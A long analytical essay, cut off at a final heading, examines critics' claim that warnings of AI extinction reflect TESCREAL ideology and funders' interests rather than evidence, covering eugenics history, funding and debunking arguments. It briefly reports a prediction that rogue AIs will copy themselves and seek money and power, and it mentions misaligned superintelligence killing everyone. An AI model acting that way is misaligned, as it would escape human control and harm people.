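# The charge that AI-doom arguments are ideology rather than evidence

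## Who makes the charge, and what it would have to show

For more than a decade, some AI researchers, philosophers and technology executives have warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. They usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to match or exceed people across most tasks, or a superintelligence that would far surpass them. The researchers, organisations and funders who work to prevent such a catastrophe (the "safety community") call it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential.

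Some critics trace warnings of AI doom to the beliefs and interests of the people who give them, and find little evidence for the warnings themselves. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres hold that the fear of AI, like the ambition to build it, grew out of seven related techno-utopian ideologies, which they call the TESCREAL bundle after their initials. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar charge but put more emphasis on hype. Many other people who study the ethics of AI do not share this view.

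### The critics and their history

Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI research team until 2020. Democracy Now! reported in *Deep Unlearning* (2026) that Google fired her that year for writing a paper on the financial and environmental costs of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and on their tendency to promote racism. The paper became famous as "Stochastic Parrots" because it compares a language model to a parrot that strings words together by probability. Bender was one of her co-authors. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

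In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, describes being an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019 and cites a 2023 survey that ranks them sixth among contributors to the literature on existential risk. Torres is therefore a first-hand witness to what members believed up to 2019, but less so for the years since.

The public break came in 2021, with essays such as "The Dangerous Ideas of 'Longtermism' and 'Existential Risk'", which *Current Affairs* published that July. The acronym followed in early 2023, while Torres and Gebru were drafting a paper together, partly to avoid repeating seven long words. Torres explained it to general readers that June in the Truthdig article "The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares".

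On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots". The paper's authors issued a formal response on 31 March, which PC Gamer covered in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real, but objected to its "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds. Fox Business quoted this objection in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations. The authors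 wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Gebru and Torres argued in their full paper, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, that the drive for AGI descends from Anglo-American eugenics. Bender and Hanna published their book *The AI Con* in 2025.

Critics renewed the charge in autumn 2026, as talk of an AI apocalypse spread among politicians of the left and the right. On 17 September, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) published a reading list for anxious readers, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, which repeated the book's verdict that the evidence for the doom scenarios is "thin", perhaps nonexistent. On 1 October, Gebru, who had just won a Right Livelihood Award, called claims of existential risk overblown in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). By 19 October,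 Torres was in talks with about fifteen academics and activists to found an anti-TESCREAL institute (Torres 2026, *Humor and Dread*).

### The seven ideologies

In the order of the acronym, and mostly following Torres's account in Truthdig:

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to re-engineer the human species and produce "posthumans", with indefinitely long lives, for example, or new senses.
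- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, with a creed of perpetual progress and self-transformation. It is now mostly defunct.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that technological change will outrun human comprehension, perhaps because AI improves itself, and that this moment (the Singularity) will help bring about a utopia.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, is the hope that humans will merge with machines, upload their minds and eventually engineer spacetime itself.
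- Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, whose members try to reason better. It has nothing to do with Descartes.
- Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how their money and careers can do the most good.
- Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, since most of the people who will ever live may live there.

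*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan's critique of the whole concept, defines transhumanism in much the same way. Brennan and Torres disagree about whether the seven ideologies belong together. Torres thinks they share the core goals of building superintelligence, turning humanity into posthumans or replacing it with them, and filling the universe with trillions of digital people.

It is less clear who counts as a believer. The Truthdig article first describes a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses "most or all" of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of its parts. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, uses a third test, acceptance of the dominant Silicon Valley worldview. An effective altruist who reads LessWrong and gives to malaria charities passes the second test, which is the loosest, but may fail the other two. The loosest test makes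 it easy to show that most people who warn of AI catastrophe are TESCREALists, but that tells us little about what they believe or why.

### Five claims in one charge

People who call AI-doom arguments ideological tend to run together five claims, which need different evidence.

1. The ideas have tainted roots. This is the claim about eugenics, and historians can test it against texts.
2. Funders' interests sustain the ideas. Gebru told the writer Gil Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that the billionaires who pour money into AI, among them Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, are the same people who talk about it as an existential risk.
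3. The arguments change while the conclusion stays. A person who started from the conclusion would reach for a new argument whenever an old one failed. Someone who was learning from new evidence would change arguments too, so the detail of what changed, and when, has to decide between them.
4. Talk of doom distracts from present harms, meaning harm that AI does now. Hanna and Bender, in an essay for Scientific American, pointed to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care. For the journalist Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, the neglected subjects are data centres and AI in war.
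5. The capabilities that the warnings assume are not real. Gebru's complaint on Democracy Now! was that executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing and superintelligent.

Only the claim about capabilities bears directly on whether AI could kill everyone. If AI systems cannot become powerful enough, the warnings are wrong, whoever gives them. Tainted origins, funders with a stake in the issue and shifting arguments are reasons to put less trust in the people who give the warnings. The distraction claim is about priorities, and it could be true even if the danger were real, because a society can neglect wrongful arrests while it worries about that danger.

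The distraction claim also involves values. Gebru told Duran that in 2015 she asked Musk why he did not regard climate change as the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill everyone and AI could. Even if they had agreed on every forecast, they might still have disagreed about how much worse it would be for everyone to die than for a few people to survive.

### Where the critics differ

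Bender and Gebru reject the premise that a superintelligence is coming. Speaking to Duran, Gebru summed up her message to the press as "Magical machine gods don't exist." When reporters ask how she knows, she replies that she is the wrong person to ask, which puts the burden of proof on those who predict a superintelligence. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna treat "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and "boosters", who want AI built faster (others call them accelerationists), as two versions of the same position, since both believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful.

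Torres now writes as if such a machine may well arrive. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (4 September 2026), Torres accused AI companies of deploying "extremely dangerous technologies" without the public's consent. The companies say that a "misaligned" superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would kill everyone. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, a November appeal to journalists, Torres answers that a superintelligence "aligned" with the TESCREAL worldview, in which posthumans are supposed to take our place, would probably end our species too.

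Much here depends on what counts as extinction. Torres explains in the essay on AI successionism that most TESCREALists want the posthumans to be transformed humans, people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. Torres describes that future as the end of the species, but a transhumanist could describe it as survival in another form, and no experiment on an AI system would settle the disagreement.

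Torres also takes accidental catastrophe more seriously than Gebru or Bender do. In mid-November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft's email service, US air traffic and several large banks. Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap*, quoted a former OpenAI employee's prediction that rogue AIs will copy themselves and seek money and power, and wondered whether the week had been a preview. This was speculation, based in the case of the grounded flights on the timing of a new AI system that advises air traffic controllers. Still, Torres, one of the two people who developed the TESCREAL concept, does not treat powerful AI as a fantasy.

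The critics disagree about motive, too. Torres argues that the AI companies began as an attempt to realise a utopian vision, and that profit became a significant factor only after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Gebru puts more weight on marketing, defence contracts and "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise sees the extinction story as something the industry has imposed. Sincere believers and cynical salesmen can work in the same company, and one person can be a bit of both. But the two should behave differently when a warning costs them money, so a critic who wants to test the charge has to say which kind of person it is about.

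### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Even if the critics are right about where the fear of AI came from, that would not show that the fear is mistaken. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. He was right about the structure, although the daydream was not evidence for it.

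The origin of a belief can matter, though. A debunking argument is an argument that a belief deserves less trust because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Suppose a man believes his horse will win because a fortune-teller said so, and she tells every customer the same. He would believe it however slow the horse was. Anyone making a debunking argument has to show that the suspect cause produced the belief, that it would have done so even if the belief were false, and that the believer has no other good grounds for it. If they succeed, the belief is unsupported, but it could still be true, just as the man's horse could still win.

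The first of these tasks is hard because Torres's own account in Truthdig places both Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks doom very unlikely, inside the bundle. So the ideology alone does not produce the warning. Evidence, temperament or financial interest could explain why some of its followers become doomers and others accelerationists. Bender and Hanna's coin metaphor suggests a reply, which is that the ideology supplies the belief both camps share, that AI will be enormously powerful. That seems a fair answer, but it would debunk only that shared belief and leave open how dangerous such AI would be if it came.

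A causal explanation also has to rule out some possible outcomes. Gebru told Duran that the companies were playing up the danger ahead of stock-market listings, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to list. Each remark may be true, but if the same motive explains both a decision to list and a decision not to, neither decision is evidence for that motive.

A calculation shows how much a debunking argument can achieve. All the numbers are invented. Someone starts with a 5% probability that AI poses a real risk of extinction. In 1,000 imaginary worlds, then, the risk is real in 50 and unreal in 950. Now a follower of the ideology issues a warning. Suppose the ideology makes such a warning nearly as likely when the risk is unreal (0.8) as when it is real (0.9). The warning then occurs in 45 of the 50 worlds with a real risk and in 760 of the other 950. Of the 805 worlds with a warning,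 45 contain a real risk, which is 5.6%. The same sum in odds is

posterior odds = prior odds × (0.9 / 0.8) = (0.05 / 0.95) × 1.125 ≈ 0.059.

If the critics are right about what causes the warning, they can fairly say that it barely changes the estimate. Ten independent warnings of this quality would raise the estimate from 5% to about 14.6%, but ten warnings from people who all took the idea from the same few texts would count for little more than one.

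If we replace the warning with an independent finding, such as an experimental result, that is five times as likely if the risk is real (0.5 versus 0.1), the finding appears in 25 of the 50 worlds where the risk is real and 95 of the 950 where it isn't. The risk is therefore real in 25 of the 120 worlds with the finding, or 20.8%. Facts about the ideology's history don't change this figure as long as the finding is independent.

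Critics can still contest it by disputing the starting point or the finding's independence. Bender and her colleagues would presumably begin far below 5%, and from a prior of 0.1% the same finding yields only about 0.5%. If believers choose which experiments to run and which results to publicise, the finding might be only 1.5 times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't, and the 5% then rises to 7.3%. The experimenter's beliefs are a reason to examine a particular experiment closely, but to support this second objection a critic would have to find a flaw in its design or reporting.

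## The case from history and texts

Gebru and Torres make the historical argument at length in their *First Monday* paper, which traces the drive for AGI to eugenics. According to the summary in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they also argue that the old eugenicists' prejudices are still widespread among the people behind that drive. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists their sources as writings by leading figures in the movement, journalists' investigations of projects and money, and historians' work on eugenics and transhumanism.

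### From Galton to the AI companies

The history begins with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He and his followers wanted to improve the "human stock" by influencing who had children. "Positive" eugenics meant more births among people they considered fit, and "negative" eugenics meant preventing births among people they considered unfit. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, California carried out forced sterilisations from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a template.

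Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. A second wave formed towards the end of the twentieth century around the prospect that genetic engineering could change people within one generation, whereas selective breeding takes many. At Truthdig's July 2023 live event, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said the main difference between the waves was the method.

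Julian Huxley links eugenics to transhumanism. The British biologist popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, writing that the human species could "transcend itself", and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Torres sees the step from eugenics to transhumanism as natural, since people who thought breeding could produce the best possible humans had no reason to stop at humans.

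The argument then turns more on people than on ideas. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, Torres's later defence of the term, starts with the Extropians of the late 1980s and 1990s. Yudkowsky, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom all took part in that movement. Bostrom went on to help found longtermism, and his institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky hired Ben Goertzel, the founder of modern cosmism, to work at his Singularity Institute. Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", which he got from a former employee, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Torres's claim that effective altruism emerged from Rationalism looks weak, because in Globaia's timeline the movement took shape in Oxford in 2011 around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, with global poverty as its first concern.

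The evidence about the companies is stronger. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that Legg and Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 because they had absorbed the movement's belief that superintelligence would be the turning point of human history. Both had moved in its circles. Legg had received $100,000 from the Canadian Singularity Institute after his doctorate and had spoken at the Singularity Summit, as Torres pointed out to Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* At the Truthdig event, Gebru described the later foundings as a series of panics. She said that Musk and others started OpenAI because Google had bought DeepMind, and that some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic because they found OpenAI too far from effective altruism.

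Torres also made the bolder claim to Hendrix that AGI would almost certainly not be a topic of discussion today if the ideologies had never existed, but this is much harder to support. The researchers who launched AI as a field proposed in 1955 to work towards machines capable of the most advanced human thought, two years before Huxley's essay and more than thirty before the Extropians organised. The ideologies may well explain why a few people pursued AGI around 2010, when the goal was unfashionable. It is less plausible that nobody else would have pursued it once the systems began to work and there was money in them.

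### Old prejudices in new texts

Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenic attitudes have survived, which makes the ancestry matter more. They cite 1996 messages on the Extropian mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom wrote to the same list that Black people were "more stupid" than white people; he apologised in 2023, though Torres complains that he did not withdraw the claim. His 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people have more children. According to Carla Cremer, a former member of the movement, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

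These are serious findings about particular people and institutions, but they are weaker evidence about a whole movement. Gebru and Torres collected damning examples without, as far as the summaries show, comparing the movement with any other group of academics or engineers. Torres said at the Truthdig event that "once you start looking" for such attitudes they turn up everywhere, but a search that counts only confirming examples would be expected to give that impression anyway. A hostile reviewer might have asked for a comparison, but the editors of the special issue told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors also said they had gathered papers on power that were struggling to get published, some of which earlier reviewers had found too negative or too sweeping.

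Torres and transhumanists also disagree about what counts as eugenics. Transhumanists who favour genetic enhancement say individuals should choose it for themselves, without the state imposing it. Torres doubts that the choice would stay free in practice. But Torres told Sirius that editing embryos to prevent terrible diseases could be permissible in some circumstances, so Torres objects to enhancement and to whoever decides what an improvement is.

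None of this is strong evidence about AI. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included dysgenic pressures alongside nuclear war and a takeover by a superintelligence. The list shows that a scholar of extinction can mistake a prejudice for a danger. That is a good reason to check every item on it, though nuclear war is a real danger.

### A machine for everything

The *First Monday* paper also makes an engineering argument that does not depend on the link to Galton. Engineers test a product against a specific job. A bridge has to carry a certain load, and a diagnostic program has to find tumours in a certain kind of scan. AGI has no such job, and its builders do not agree on what it is. OpenAI's charter describes it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goertzel and a co-author wanted a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". AI Now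 Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. In a passage that Jaiswal quotes, Gebru and Torres write that "one cannot design appropriate tests" to determine what people should and should not use a system for if it is supposed to do anything. They call such systems "unscoped", and therefore unsafe.

Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems and more. Meta took the public demonstration down after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue, told Hendrix that if you instead build a system only to diagnose disease, you have a much better chance of understanding and controlling it.

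This seems right up to a point. A hospital that wants to use a general system to read scans can test it on scans, just as it would test a narrow program. But it cannot test everything else the system might do, and that list grows with the system's abilities. Testers can search a general model for a particular danger, such as help with making a weapon, but failing to find it does not show that the danger is absent.

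People in the safety community say much the same. Brennan says their central worry is that nobody knows how to make powerful AI do what we want. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should go back to building well-defined tools, and many doomers would welcome that. Anyone who accepts the engineering argument and thinks companies may succeed in building AGI has an extra reason to fear it.

### Two sides of one coin

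Torres argues that doomers and accelerationists share intellectual ancestors and want the same posthuman future, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru calls the utopia and the apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", and Bender and Hanna use the same image for boosters and doomers.

Torres illustrates this with an imaginary party in Silicon Valley, where most of the guests are transparently modelled on real people. One guest wants superintelligence to replace us, another wants it to upload our minds, and a man named Eli wants to halt the research until someone has worked out how to give the machine our values. The narrator later realises that they all want a superintelligence whose conscious descendants will fill the galaxies. The sketch portrays a real subculture well, but Torres chose the guests, and included no one who fears superintelligence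 and would be content never to have it.

Brennan accepts much of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen can disagree as they do only because both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose quarrels would seem minor to a medieval peasant next to their shared belief in elections and equal laws. Outsiders need to know those premises to follow the argument, and Brennan thinks the TESCREAL concept is useful for that.

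Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can be persuaded that AI is dangerous without having any interest in becoming posthuman. Gebru nearly granted this at the Truthdig event, when she said that the "REAL" part of the acronym does not have to be transhumanist. She saw a utilitarian habit of maximising something in all seven ideologies. Torres agreed about the influence of utilitarianism, but added that one need not be a utilitarian to be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist. So on the critics' own account, neither transhumanism nor utilitarianism is required of all members.

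### Who is in the bundle

Torres has responded by narrowing the definition. In an FAQ on the term, Torres denied ever claiming that everyone who identifies with one of the letters is a TESCREAList, and excluded effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare. In the later defence, Torres holds that all TESCREALists "share more or less the exact same vision of the future". This is fairer than the 2023 test, which was whether someone was linked to more than one ideology, but it limits the critics' argument. The bundle now excludes people who fear AI but do not want the posthuman paradise, so it cannot explain their fear.

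Torres can avoid this problem if such people are rare, and says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. Torres argues that many never use the word because they take the view for granted, just as people rarely mention believing that the Earth is round. One LessWrong reader replied with a much lower guess, 5 to 10% of adults in the area and under 20% of tech company employees. Neither had survey data. Speaking to Sirius in 2023, Torres had called the same idea a "strong suspicion", which seems the right level of confidence.

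The seven names also overlap, which makes the looser test very easy to pass. Torres's Truthdig article treats Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations of transhumanism, and the later defence calls cosmism "nearly identical" to longtermism. A longtermist is then almost a cosmist already, so one belief links them to two ideologies. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has protested that he has never met a cosmist. Torres would answer that the old labels matter as history because, although few people now call themselves Extropians, everything else came from the Extropians or depended on them. That is a reasonable defence of the acronym as a record of how the ideologies developed, but it does not help much with working out what Habryka believes.

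In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticized the concept more harshly, calling it a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible views. Hughes is an awkward case for the critics because he is both a transhumanist and a democratic socialist. Sirius, who once edited a transhumanist magazine and remembers many of its circle as ordinary liberals, raised the variety within the movement with Torres. Torres readily conceded it, but said that Hughes had little influence compared with Bostrom. Torres also said that the term was meant to "gesture at the worst aspects" of these movements, and that those aspects had become the most influential.

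The label "conspiracy theory" is unfair to Gebru and Torres, who rely on published writings, public conferences and known friendships, and who acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views. Other observers have noticed the same cluster. The writer Douglas Rushkoff calls it "The Mindset". The right-wing commentator Richard Hanania hates the word TESCREALism and prefers "Tech Right", but he thinks Gebru and Torres identified the strands more or less correctly. Still, if the term is meant to pick out the worst of a movement, finding that those people hold bad views is no discovery. Torres concedes that it is not "entirely inaccurate" to see the word as a term of abuse.

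### The warning without longtermism

Torres maintains in *TESCREAL*, a reference entry published by Oxford, that the AGI race began as a mission to bring about utopia. If that is true, it explains why people are building AGI, but whether AGI could kill us depends on how it works and what its owners let it do.

The fear is older than the bundle and has spread beyond it. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. More recently, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists who developed the methods behind today's AI, have taken up the warning. Torres remembers that years ago it was a struggle to get people like them to take superintelligence seriously. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that Bengio "was not in that bundle" and had changed after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and she compared the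 change to religion. Her comparison may be right, but a believer can also pass on a good argument, and we can't tell whether Bengio heard one just from knowing whom he talked to.

Torres has a further reason to tie the warning to the ideology. In the Truthdig article, longtermism is a major source of the doomers' alarm, since on that view the worst thing about extinction is the trillions of future people who would never be born. Torres quotes a calculation of Bostrom's that starts from a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² digital lives. Take a project that lowers the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. Its expected value (the number of lives multiplied by the probability of saving them) is

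10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom's own figure was lower, about 10²⁰, but either number would far outweigh the good done by every charity on Earth. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the same project saves less than a billionth of one life, so the case for it depends entirely on longtermism.

It does none in the ordinary case. If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone now living, the expected number of deaths is

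0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000.

A 1% risk of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting posthumans or unborn generations. A policy that cut the risk by one hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%, would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Someone who rejects longtermism could still want that policy.

So it matters whether the people who worry about AI are thinking of probabilities like 1% or absurdly small ones. Brennan says that they generally expect advanced AI soon, and that no significant number of them have reshaped their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. Philosophers among them discuss "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny probability of an enormous benefit seems to justify anything, but they mostly treat it as a paradox to solve. Gebru remembers hearing that kind of argument made seriously, though both accounts could be accurate if they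 describe different people or different years. More than ten years before the 2023 event, someone back from an effective altruism conference told her that even a minuscule chance of a murderous superintelligence outweighed everything else, because there would be so many people in the future.

Brennan then argues that the disagreement is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who took that number seriously and saw no greater danger would have to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists do not campaign for one, because they think AI and engineered pandemics are more dangerous than climate change. On Brennan's account, whether someone worries about AI or the climate depends on whether they expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years.

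That goes a little too far, because philosophy does affect the choice of remedies. Yudkowsky has endorsed military strikes on data centres, even at the risk of nuclear war. When asked how many people may die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough must survive to rebuild, so that there is "still a chance of reaching the stars someday". If a nuclear war would kill six billion of the eight billion people alive, someone who counts only the living would accept at most four percentage points of extra risk of that war to remove three points of extinction risk, since each amounts to 240 million expected deaths. Someone who also counts 10⁵² future lives would accept far more. Brennan replies that governments have weighed nuclear risks against other dangers since 1945, and that the moratorium on AI which Torres supports would also need some threat of force behind it. Both points are fair, but neither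 changes how much more nuclear risk someone would accept if they counted future lives.

Critics can best answer the figure of 80 million expected deaths by questioning the 1% probability behind it. That probability is a judgement, since there are no past cases of AGI from which to calculate it. If the people who supply it learned to think about AI from the same few books, multiplying it by eight billion only makes their opinion look like a measurement. By the same method, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by an invasion from space comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and no government is preparing for that. In 2023 Torres gave Sirius some grounds for a low estimate, citing strong doubts about an intelligence explosion and the lack of an obvious path from systems like ChatGPT to AGI. These are claims about technology, so AI's progress since then is more relevant to them than anything in Galton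 or Huxley.

A critic who declines to name any number still has this problem. Claiming that the danger amounts to fewer than a thousand expected deaths means putting its probability below one in eight million, which also requires evidence.

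## The case from money and from changing arguments

Critics can also ask who paid the people who supply such estimates. Much of the money came from a few men who made fortunes in technology or cryptocurrency. The same men funded both people who warn about AI and companies that build it.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute, for research grants | $10 million gift |
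| December 2015 | Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and others | OpenAI, then a non-profit | $1 billion in pledges |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million gift over three years |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network | Future of Life Institute | Gift of cryptocurrency, then worth about $665 million |
| May 2021 | Jaan Tallinn and other investors | Anthropic | $124 million investment |
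| April 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency businesses, including FTX | Anthropic | About $500 million investment |
| February to June 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Projects in AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes | $132 million in grants and investments |

Most of these figures come from announcements by the funders and recipients. The pledges to OpenAI were much larger than the payments. The company said in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, had earlier invested in DeepMind, and so had Thiel's venture fund. Thiel also gave money to Yudkowsky's institute.

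Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long been the largest funder of AI safety research. When it made the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers advised the foundation and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of one of the researchers.

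Gebru is right, then, that the same people have funded AI and called it an existential risk. It is harder to establish how the money affected anyone's beliefs. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence years before any of the gifts in the table, so the gifts did not create the idea, but they affected who could work on it full time. A donor who thinks AI may kill everyone will mostly fund people who agree. After ten years, most of the full-time specialists will hold that view, even if nobody distorted a result to please a funder. I think this is the most damaging part of the funding record, because a head count of AI safety researchers is then weak evidence of whether the danger is real.

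Funders did not control what the recipients concluded, though. Thiel turned against the people he had once supported, and in private lectures in 2025 he said a modern Antichrist would be someone who wants to stop science, like Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky did not soften his view. The field lost one of its largest funders when FTX collapsed in November 2022, yet warnings of extinction became far more common in 2023. ChatGPT is the obvious reason, and other donors remained, so this is only weak evidence that the belief could survive without the money.

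### How the field forms its beliefs

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how these ideas spread. They used the concept of an "epistemic culture" from the sociology of science, meaning the practices a community uses to produce knowledge and decide what counts as knowledge. They traced the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, then described four ways people develop and pass on the ideas: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that community-building and research reinforce each other.

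A student might come across the argument for AI doom on a forum, take career advice from an organisation that already ranks AI among the most pressing problems, win a prize for an essay about it, and then write a paper that cites other people from the forum. All of this could happen without anyone outside the community judging the student's work.

People close to the field have made similar complaints. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Several safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named insularity when asked about the community's mistakes.

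Ahmed and colleagues studied one community in depth and left parallel communities aside, so their study cannot show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics, or than any other young field with its own conferences and donors. Hendrix reported that the editors of the *First Monday* issue that carried the study argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists constrain what computer scientists can publish. If they are right, we should also be wary of reassuring papers from company laboratories.

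### Sincere believers or salesmen

In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) describes the field's founders as sincere utopians who realised that superintelligence might kill everyone before it delivered their utopia. They could have called for a permanent ban, but on Bostrom's definition, never reaching the utopia would itself be an existential catastrophe, so they set out to make superintelligence safe. Karen Hao also spoke of "quasi-religious movements" in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* (2026).

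Gebru's more cynical account is that the warnings are marketing. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she told Goodman (2026) that executives also lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws.

If giving warnings starts to lose people money, we should expect those who believe the warnings to keep giving them, and those who use them as a sales pitch to stop, or at least to avoid any rule that would hurt their business.

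OpenAI's record fits the salesman fairly well. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for a licensing agency and signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In August 2024 the company opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Two days before Gebru's interview with Goodman, AI executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, the kind of self-regulation she was complaining about. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed too, and neither is known for warning of extinction, so companies evidently don't need talk of doom to get such an agreement.

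Research by other critics of the industry supports this. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how AI companies capture regulation and found that the most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Fear of extinction may still help particular companies. When Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out with AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company was frightening legislators into regulating open-source models "out of existence", as Fortune reported. Such regulation would help Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. Meta had the opposite interest, since it gave its own models away.

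People who want fewer rules than Gebru does now also use the phrase "regulatory capture". A reporter told PBS in September 2026 that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, uses it to describe Anthropic's warnings. That February, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had $125 million to oppose candidates who favour stricter AI laws. Tom's Hardware reported in *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* that a site with indirect ties to the fund used AI "reporters" to approach its critics. The fund said it had not known about the site.

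The AI ethics critics have funders and commitments too. Gebru's institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur, and Torres's essay on AI safety includes an appeal for 92 more paying subscribers. These sums are tiny compared with the industry's, and they do not make the critics wrong. But anyone who dismisses a warning about AI solely because of a financial interest would have to dismiss these critics' objections for the same reason.

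### People who paid to warn

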